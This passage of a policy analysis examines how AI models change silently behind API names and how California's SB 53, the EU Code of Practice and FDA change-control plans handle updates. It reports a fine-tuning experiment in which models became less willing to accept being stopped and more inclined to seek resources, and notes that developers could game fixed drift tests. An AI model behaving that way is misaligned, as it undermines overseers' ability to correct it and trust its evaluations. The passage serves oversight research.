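OpenAI's GPT-5 card, one of the most detailed in the sample, is 40 pages long and has safety scores for several variants in each category of harmful content. OpenAI called the variants `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but developers request snapshots by names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't state which snapshot produced which scores.

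An auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot dated 7 August is the model described in the August card, but has no way to confirm it. The guess becomes less useful once OpenAI revises the model.

DeepSeek has served many models under the name `deepseek-chat`, which developers have been able to call since May 2024. Its public release notes recorded ten releases under that name over nineteen months. Even with these notes, a jailbreak rate reported for `deepseek-chat` without a date does not identify which model was tested. A company that tested the model before adopting it would have had to follow the release notes and repeat its tests. Google's redirected Gemini preview caused similar confusion, with the added problem that its name contained a date.

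Anthropic came closest to naming the tested version. From the Claude 4.6 generation onwards, its documentation describes undated identifiers as fixed snapshots, according to Abraham and Bucknall, although their paper also lists `claude-sonnet-4-6` as an alias. Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it had run the evaluations on the final released snapshot. A reader can use that statement and a fixed identifier to at least connect the card to a name in the API.

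However, some results in the card come from other versions. For certain dangerous capabilities, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate risk, because the released model is unlikely to be more dangerous than the worst version tested. But if outsiders repeat the test on the public model and get a lower score, they can't tell whether Anthropic has since changed the model or the published score came from a different version.

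Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, which is more precise than a version name. The hash is a short code computed from the deployed files, and changing even one bit of them produces a different code. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so an evaluator can record the hash next to a test result and call the same version months later.

Abraham and Bucknall consider Replicate's hash the strongest link they found, and it shows that permanent identifiers are practical in a commercial service. Users still have to trust that Replicate runs the files that match the hash, since they see only the answers. A closed developer could publish a hash of its weights without revealing them. Outsiders could not check the hash, but an auditor with access to the servers could. If the developer later substituted another model, its hash would not match the published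 one. A hash of the weights would not cover the system prompt, filters or routing, so the developer would have to include those separately.

### Faults behind a fixed identifier

Even a correctly identified snapshot can behave differently from one week to the next. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in the systems that run Claude made some answers worse between early August and mid-September 2025.

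From 5 August a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.8% at first, to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others. The error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, and it stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

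The second fault, a misconfiguration that began on 25 August, put unlikely tokens into some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so a question in English could get a reply containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third fault came from a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and could remove the most probable next token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed this fault for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It did not say what share of requests the second or third fault affected.

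Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial deployments did not reveal the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic acknowledged the problems in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began. The notice listed what was apparently the compiler fault as resolved, but three days later Anthropic reversed the same code change for Opus 3 after more complaints.

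None of these faults would have changed a version name or a hash of the weights. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its technical explanation makes this credible, but outsiders could not check it. The company promised more sensitive tests and continuous evaluation of the systems customers use. The second promise is particularly relevant to safety documentation because developers usually evaluate a model before launch, on a setup that may differ from the public service.

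### How outsiders detect a change

Outsiders can monitor an API without the developer's help. The main difficulty is that a model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed, so the tester has to compare many answers statistically.

Gao and colleagues send the same prompts to a reference model and to the API they want to check, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as often as two from the same set. They then calculate:

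distance = average match within the reference set + average match within the API set − 2 × average match between the sets

Chance alone will make the distance differ slightly from zero. To see how large it can get by chance, the tester repeatedly mixes the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance. If the real distance is larger than nearly all of the random ones, the two models probably differ.

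Gao and colleagues altered models by lowering their numerical precision or adding a watermark. With 25 prompts and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected a median of 77.4% of these changes. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the test prompts were unrelated text from Wikipedia. It was much worse at detecting a modest reduction in precision to 16 bits.

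In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 deployments of four Llama models at nine companies against the weights Meta had published. They flagged 11 as different, for less than a dollar per audit. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose deployments all passed. He disclosed this and wrote that the company had not seen the results before publication.

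Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a far cheaper method for APIs that return log probabilities in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Before it produces each token, a model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" several times, requesting one token each time. They average the log probability of each candidate token, then measure how far these averages have moved since an earlier date. Averaging is necessary because the values fluctuate with the hardware and with other users' requests.

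The researchers tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, it scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a short algebra exam and 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Researchers have used log probabilities to extract confidential details of a model's design, which gives developers a reason to withhold them.

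*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only ordinary text. It searches for border inputs, which are prompts for which the model gives two possible first tokens almost exactly the same score. The temperature, which controls randomness, is set as low as the API allows. The probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is the model's score for the token and *T* is the temperature.

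Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time. If an update raises one score by just 0.01 and the temperature is 0.001, the odds become exp(10) to one, or about 22,000 to one, and the other token almost never appears. On an ordinary prompt, where one token already leads by a wide margin, the same update would have no visible effect. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, in general, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost undetectable on ordinary prompts and extremely easy to detect on border inputs, where the top tokens are tied.

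To find border inputs, the researchers send random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial APIs, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later they send the kept prompts again and compare the mix of answers with the earlier mix.

| Method | What the API must provide | Cost | Use on live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text of several dozen tokens | $146 a year for hourly tests | 31 endpoints, 11 flagged |
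| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year for hourly tests | 189 endpoints, hourly for more than four months |
| Border inputs | One token of text at low temperature | About a thirtieth of earlier text-only methods | 131 endpoints |

The yearly costs, which assume GPT-4.1 prices, make continuous monitoring affordable even for a small research group, at least where the API returns the necessary information. Across the 189 monitored endpoints, six of the ten providers together accounted for 36 likely changes, at rates ranging from 0.8 changes per endpoint a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks.

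### What a detected change leaves unexplained

None of these methods can establish that a model matches its system card. Gao and colleagues could audit Llama because Meta had published the weights. For a closed model, the tester has to compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. If they match, the model has probably not changed since the first test, but it may already have differed from the version described in the card.

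A developer could publish a reference sample from the evaluated snapshot, such as ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Anyone could then repeat the test by Gao and colleagues on the public API for about a dollar. The developer would also have to publish the system prompt and settings it used, and readers would have to trust that the sample was genuine. A match would not prove that the models were identical. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the same test to unofficial services that claimed to sell access to well-known models, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

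These tests also don't identify the cause of a change. New weights, lower precision, a rewritten system prompt and different chips can all change a model's answers, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately don't try to distinguish between them. The cause may not matter much to a programmer whose application has stopped working, but someone checking whether a safety evaluation still applies needs to know whether the change came from a new chip or a new round of training.

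Statistical distance is also a poor guide to practical consequences. Gao and colleagues found that it accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test (R² = 0.392). A single training step that one method detects may be harmless. Conversely, if a developer switched off a filter that blocks only questions about biological weapons, a tester who used only harmless prompts, such as "x", would see no change.

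Intermittent faults are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a tester who collected ten independent answers would have had only about an 8% chance of getting any from the wrong server. Even if the error affected 16% of requests, most samples of ten would have contained only one or two such answers. The methods work on APIs, but most people use chatbots, where a developer may serve several versions at once.

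To learn whether a model has become less safe, outsiders have to repeat safety tests, which can miss real changes. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and then asked them whether they would seek extra resources, accept being stopped and carry out harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B, which answers without reasoning first, became steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%.

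Measurements inside Qwen showed that it had been changing all along, and its answers also became steadily worse when Kaplan switched off its reasoning. A developer could therefore test such a model in its default mode, find no change, and still serve less safe answers to customers who turn reasoning down to save money. The experiment covers only two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, so it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial updates. But it is a good reason to state the reasoning setting beside every safety score, as OpenAI did for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

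### Three triggers for disclosure

Outsiders can't detect every change, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when developers should disclose one. Current regulations rely on terms such as "material change", mostly without a clear measure of behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall would replace these terms with three triggers for disclosure.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
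|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A large shift in the answers to many fixed prompts, for example in their content or format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

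The proposal describes its numerical thresholds as illustrative but contains no numbers. It doesn't specify how far a benchmark score must move, how much drift is too much, or how many days a developer has to log a change, so a regulator would have to complete the triggers.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably not have set off the capability trigger, since it did well in offline tests and refusals were not the problem. The drift trigger might have worked, because the new tone was obvious to users within days, but only if the fixed prompts included the kind of personal conversations where the flattery appeared. OpenAI would then have had to update its documentation, which would have informed users without necessarily delaying the launch.

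The component trigger would have covered the edits to Grok's prompt and the shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but it only works if the developer knows what it has changed. xAI brought back Grok's old instructions by accident, OpenAI shortened its Extended setting by mistake, and Anthropic's routing fault grew after a traffic adjustment that had seemed routine. Regular drift tests on the live service guard better against such accidents because they don't depend on anyone noticing the change first.

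The list of components surprisingly omits the model's weights. A developer that retrained a model slightly and stayed below the capability and drift thresholds would have nothing to report, even though a one-word edit to the system prompt would need an entry. OpenAI's o4-mini snapshot of June 2025, meant only to adjust the length of answers, might have gone unreported under these rules. Regulators could fix this by adding weights to the list, which would be a very small burden on developers.

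Because small declines can add up over several updates, the thresholds should apply to the change since the version in the last full system card rather than since the previous update.

Setting the drift threshold would be difficult because the best tests are so sensitive. If any detectable difference counted, a developer might have to update its documentation whenever it moved a model to different chips. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would also raise about 88 alarms a year for a model that never changed. A sensible rule would use a cheap test to decide when to look more closely, then base the duty to disclose on how the model's answers to important questions had changed. It would also need a separate limit for each subject, because the harm in Kaplan's experiment was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour and a single overall score would not have shown it.

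Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to object to higher compliance costs, more exposure to audits and less freedom to make quick changes. They don't estimate the costs, which would probably vary widely between triggers. Logging a prompt edit takes minutes, and the computing for drift tests can be very cheap, but a full evaluation may need outside experts and take weeks or months. Most of the cost would therefore depend on the capability threshold. If it were too low, a company that launches every three weeks could face a new evaluation before finishing the last one, and might postpone useful safety fixes to avoid triggering another.

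Developers could also game fixed tests. A company that knows the prompts can keep the model's scores on them stable while the model changes in other ways, and it could easily recognise an hourly request consisting of the letter "x". Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem. New prompts also make scores from different dates harder to compare. To measure drift properly, testers would have to run both the old and the new version on each new set, so developers would need to keep the snapshot from the last full system card available for as long as they rely on that card.

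## When a changed model needs a new report under California and EU law

California and the EU already require developers to document some changes to their models, whereas the disclosure triggers that Abraham and Bucknall suggest are only a proposal. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the EU, companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice send the European Commission a Model Report on each of their most capable models, and must update it when their reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Because California's rule depends on how much the model has changed and the EU's depends mainly on how much the risk has changed, an update can require a report in one place and not the other.

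### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it.

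Large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

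A developer complies by putting this information in a system card or model card. Companies that already publish a full card on launch day have little to add, so the law mainly affects those that publish late. Google documented its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview after 22 days. If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Google would have had to argue that the preview was not yet deployed. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026, when the law was in force, and its card is dated six days later. That date alone does not prove a violation, because the company may have published the required information elsewhere or replaced an earlier edition of the card.

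The required contents of a report suit a new model better than an updated one. A developer does not have to identify the exact version, describe what changed or compare the new version with the old one. The developer could legally repeat most of its previous report with a new release date and revised risk summaries.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate in writing. The summaries are confidential, though an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A quarterly summary could easily arrive after a model has launched. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available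 inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

A large developer that fails to publish a compliant report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same penalty applies if it fails to follow its own safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

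The ban on misleading statements could also apply to old system cards. If an update makes a published risk summary untrue, the summary may mislead people who read it afterwards. However, SB 53 does not settle whether a company "makes" a statement by leaving it online.

### Who decides what "substantially modified" means

The legislature did not define the term, so each large developer sets its own test and must describe in its safety framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Smaller frontier developers must also produce a report for the same kind of change, but they don't have to publish a framework and so don't have to disclose a test.

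California lawmakers had other definitions to choose from. AB 2013, a state law on training data, requires new documentation after a substantial modification, which it defines as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. SB 53 does not adopt this definition, though a court could look to it for guidance. SB 1047, the broader frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "post-training modification". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the term covered changing a model's capabilities by any means, such as fine-tuning it, giving it tools or data, removing its safeguards or integrating it into other software.

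OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's safety framework for SB 53, doesn't contain the phrase "substantially modified". OpenAI describes in some detail when it will update reports on models that the EU AI Act covers. For all models within the framework, it says only that it "may from time to time" run lighter-touch evaluations to decide whether a report needs an update, such as when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. These evaluations are optional and the framework gives no threshold, so readers can't predict which updates will get a new report. OpenAI could argue that the framework still describes how the company decides, which is what SB 53 requires.

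OpenAI's recent practice gives some idea of which model changes it thinks need a new report. In June 2026 it published only a release note for an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, but in August it published test results for new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. If GPT-5.5 Instant exceeds the compute threshold and the June update was a substantial modification, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a transparency report for it. Neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's framework provides a way to tell whether those conditions were met.

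In a post on its SB 53 framework, Anthropic proposed a federal law that would require developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it did not define the phrase there. JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* advises developers to define "substantial modification" in internal policy and mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes. An internal definition would help a company's staff decide consistently, but outsiders could check those decisions only if the company published the definition.

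A published definition would also be legally enforceable, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A promise to publish a new report whenever a benchmark score rises by five points is easier to break than a promise to consider whether a report is appropriate. A developer can also change its definition, but it must publish any "material modification" of its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't define that term either (DLA Piper, 2025).

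No California agency is specifically required to clarify "substantially modified". Earlier drafts let the Attorney General adjust some of the law's definitions, but lawmakers replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the legislature would have to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The department's first recommendations, due by 1 January 2027, will cover "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified".

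### Previews and limited access in California

Under California law, a developer deploys a frontier model by letting anyone outside the company use it, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. The only exception is for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can give an unfinished checkpoint to outside testers without publishing a report. Labeling a model "preview" or "experimental", or offering it free of charge, does not exempt it.

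A public preview is a harder case. Google defended its Gemini 2.5 Pro preview as a way to gather feedback, which is arguably part of developing a model. But most chatbot users want help with their own work, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether the developer's purpose or the user's counts. A developer that advertises a preview to the general public as its best model would have difficulty arguing that evaluation is the main purpose.

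Giving selected partners early access to a model could count as deploying it, depending on whether the primary purpose is evaluation. Google's partners, for instance, gave feedback on Gemini 4 Argon before its public launch but also used it for real security work. If the primary purpose was evaluation, Google did not have to publish a transparency report until the public launch. Otherwise, it had to publish one when the first partner got access, because a model can be "deployed" without being public.

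### When the EU requires an updated Model Report

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". These are generally models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, although the Commission's AI Office can add or exempt individual models. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. Those that decline, such as Meta, must show compliance by other adequate means, according to METR (2026).

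The rules on Model Reports are in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), one of the Code's three chapters. In the report, a signatory explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. The Code specifies four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The Code gives these examples:

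- One of the conditions that the developer named in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it is able to access have materially changed, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or the developer has integrated it into different products.
- The model or a similar one was involved in a serious incident or near miss.
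- New evidence or better testing methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The second and third examples cover changes that might not count as modifying the model under California law. For example, when Google added computer use to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the Code would have required an updated Model Report if the new tool materially undermined the risk justification.

A company may also have to update its report when the model has not changed. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after discovering security incidents in its own evaluations. A discovery like this could require a new Model Report in the EU, but not a new transparency report in California, which requires one only when a company deploys a new or modified model.

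The deadline depends on the reason for the update. If the developer deliberately makes a change that requires an updated report, it must complete the risk assessment and the report before it offers the changed model in the EU. If it discovers a problem later, it must finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time". In either case, it must give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update. The office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer promptly submits an interim report with its main reasons for going ahead.

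An updated Model Report must contain current versions of the required sections, including the model description, risk justification, test results, safeguards and any reports from outside evaluators. The developer can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. The report must also include a changelog, with a version number and date, that explains how and why the report changed. These requirements are much more useful for tracking updates than California's list of contents, but the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

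Signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. OpenAI makes a somewhat looser promise in its framework, to "determine whether to update" the report every six months.

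At the current pace of releases, few flagship models will reach this deadline. Anthropic followed Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, and Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 after another 69 days. Once a stronger model is available, the older one may no longer be among the company's most capable, even if many people still use it. The six-month rule therefore offers little protection against gradual changes in cheaper, widely used models.

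To count as "similarly safe or safer", a model must meet three conditions for each systemic risk. The developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could increase the risk.

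The developer of such a model does not need to complete the six-month update or get an independent external evaluation. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. This exemption suits minor revisions and smaller versions of an existing model. A new flagship that is better at hacking would not qualify for the exemption in the cyberattack category, even if it refused more harmful requests than its predecessor.

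### When a new version is the same model

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the same developer later does to the model, before or after release. A developer can therefore retrain a model, rename it and launch it with a new system card, but still be offering the same model under EU law.

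This may let the developer update an existing Model Report instead of starting a new one, but the developer must still assess the new version, because the Code requires an update before release if the change materially undermines the risk justification. This could also affect deadlines, because developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. A company that builds a 2026 product on one of those older models could argue that the product has the same grace period, although this would let a much more capable version avoid the rules for longer.

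The guidelines also contain a compute threshold, but it applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company generally becomes responsible as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification would have to use more than 3 × 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original training compute and the model has systemic risk, it can use a third of 10²⁵ as the threshold.

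Very few companies that fine-tune a frontier model will come close to this threshold. The threshold is easy to check but a poor measure of danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Changes to a system prompt, filter or tool do not count towards it because they involve no training.

### Four changes under both sets of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to four hypothetical changes. In each case, a large developer headquartered in California has signed the EU Code, its model exceeds both compute thresholds, and anyone in California or the EU can use the model.

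| Change | New transparency report in California? | Updated Model Report in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Probably not; open if the old prompt contained an important safeguard | Only if the edit materially undermines the risk justification |
| Post-training update that alters tone | Open | Probably not immediately; possibly at the six-month update |
| Public preview replaced by a better checkpoint | Yes if the improvement is substantial, unless the preview counts as development | Yes, before the switch, if the improvement materially undermines the risk justification |
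| New model built on an old base | Yes | Probably yes, although an update to the old report may be enough |

Most edits to a model's system prompt probably don't require a new report in California, because the reporting duty concerns modified versions of a model and a prompt edit leaves the weights unchanged. But SB 53 defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", and someone could argue that this includes the prompt. The argument would be strongest where the developer relies on the prompt as a safeguard, as xAI did with Grok 4.

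In the EU, a Model Report must include the system prompt, so even a minor edit to the prompt makes part of the report out of date. An outdated prompt alone does not require an update to the report. The May 2025 prompt edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide" had nothing to do with weapons, hacking or loss of control. It might have involved harmful manipulation, since someone had instructed a popular chatbot to promote a political claim, but it is unclear whether one such instruction would materially undermine a justification that covers the whole model.

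**A post-training update that alters tone.** An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 changes the model's weights, and users noticed the difference within days. Such an update is a substantial modification in the ordinary sense of the words, and it would probably meet the definition in AB 2013. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and that a more flattering model is no better at making weapons. SB 53 can be read either way. Even if a new report were required, it would not have to mention flattery, because the required risk summaries cover only catastrophic risks.

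Under the EU Code, a change in a model's tendencies can require the developer to update its report only if the change affects the justification for accepting systemic risks. Most changes in tone would not affect it. Flattery that made users easier to influence might be relevant to harmful manipulation, which OpenAI calls an exploratory area in its framework. If the model was among the company's most capable, the developer would also have to include the change in its next six-month update, unless another exception applied.

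**A preview replaced by a better checkpoint.** Suppose a developer releases a public preview in March and points the same name to a stronger version in May, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In California, the developer would probably have to publish a report in March. Whether it must publish another in May depends on its own test for a substantial modification. Better coding could be a reason to reassess cyberattack risks, but a fix to answer formatting would not be. If the developer could show that the preview's primary purpose was development, it would not have to publish a report for either version until it deployed one of them.

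In the EU, supplying a model free of charge in the course of business counts as placing it on the market, so the developer would have to submit a Model Report for the March version. The May checkpoint is the same model because it comes from the same pre-training run. If its improved coding materially undermined the risk justification, the developer would have to finish a new assessment and an updated report before redirecting the name to it. A plan to release an even stronger model in June would excuse the developer from a six-month update but not from this one.

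Google built Gemini 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash and gave it its own name and model card. California's SB 53 would require a transparency report for a model built this way if the total compute, including that used for the base, exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The law covers both new models and substantially modified old ones, so it hardly matters which the product is. SB 53 is less clear about distillation, where a developer trains a new, smaller network on a larger model's answers. The smaller network might not reach 10²⁶ operations by itself, and the law does not specify whether the larger model's training counts.

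In the EU, the new product is legally the same model if it didn't involve a new large pre-training run. The developer still has to update the Model Report before launch if the product's risks are materially different, which is likely for a new flagship. If the product is a smaller or weaker version, the developer may qualify for the exemptions for similarly safe models. A new large pre-training run would create a new model that needs its own Model Report, but it isn't always clear when extra training on an old base counts as one.

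### Arguments over the broad standard and its enforcement

Supporters of a broad standard can argue that developers change their products so often that requiring a risk summary for every bug fix or edited sentence in a system prompt would give companies a reason to combine or postpone updates. A precise threshold would also become outdated quickly as benchmarks saturated. The California committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and noted that the bill required developers to explain their practices without prescribing standards. During the drafting of the EU Code, industry lobbyists objected to mandatory compliance reports every six months, arguing that they would divert safety engineers to redundant paperwork. The lobbyists wanted updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile.

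These are good reasons not to require a full report for every change, but they don't justify letting each developer decide in private which changes are substantial. A company has an interest in deciding that an update is minor, especially if a report would delay its launch. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees responsible for critical safety risks if they report violations. But when the company decides which modifications are substantial, even a well-informed employee may be unsure whether there is a violation to report.

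In an early complaint under SB 53, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating the law by not following its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed this and said that a statement in the model's safety report clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute shows how ambiguous wording in a company's own document can make a violation hard to establish, though it did not test the meaning of "substantially modified".

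The EU has stronger powers. From August 2026 the Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also receives the Model Reports, so its staff can question a developer's reasoning about an update without waiting for a leak. Commission staff still depend on the developer to report changes it considers immaterial, unless they ask about them or evaluate the model themselves.

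California could reduce the uncertainty without requiring additional full reports. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they identify substantial modifications, so the Attorney General could insist on explanations specific enough for an outsider to apply. A developer could also keep a dated list of the updates it did not consider substantial, with a sentence about the tests it ran on each. This would take little time and would let regulators examine borderline decisions later. Neither California nor the EU lets a developer agree with regulators in advance on which future changes will need no new report, as makers of AI medical devices can in the US.

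## How US medical device rules handle planned AI updates

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can get some updates authorised before they build them. The maker describes the planned changes, and the tests they must pass, in a predetermined change control plan, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The maker can then retrain its model and release the result without a new application, as long as the change is in the plan and passes those tests. Device makers therefore have to commit to their tests in advance, whereas AI developers choose the tests for a system card or addendum themselves and can do so after seeing the results.

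### Why retrained devices needed a new rule

A device maker generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This works for products whose design stays the same for years, but a model that improves with new patient data might need an application for every round of retraining. The maker would then have a reason to leave an outdated model in use.

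The FDA suggested change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022 Congress added them to federal law as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which covers all types of device, with or without AI. The FDA explained how it applies the law to AI in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, from 2025, describes the same three parts of a plan. Most of the guidance is recommendations, but makers have to follow a plan once the FDA has authorised it.

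### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also covers how often the maker expects to update the device, whether updates will install automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a few specific changes that the maker can test. Typical changes include higher accuracy after retraining on the same kind of data, compatibility with more scanners, and better results for a patient group on which the maker previously had too little data. Every change must stay within the device's intended use.

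The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect new data, retrain the model, test its performance against set pass marks, and release each update. The maker must keep test data separate from training data. If an update fails a test for reasons connected with the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the update.

The FDA wants makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. One of its hypothetical examples is a patient monitor whose maker wants it to give fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, but suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a drop of up to three percentage points. If each update lost two points, every one would pass a comparison with the previous version, but the second would detect only 86% of emergencies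 and fail the comparison with the original. Comparing each version with the original would therefore stop the gradual decline that could go unnoticed in a series of OpenAI addenda.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This kind of assessment has to consider interactions like those in OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone.

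### What users learn and when a plan stops applying

The FDA recommends that makers tell users in the labelling that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the maker should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance, and explain how users will hear about updates, for example through a version history. The public summary of the FDA's decision should include the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each update must reach, though makers can leave out trade secrets.

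The FDA illustrates the limits of a plan with hypothetical devices. The table gives some of its examples.

| Device | Change | New application needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms after retraining, as planned | No |
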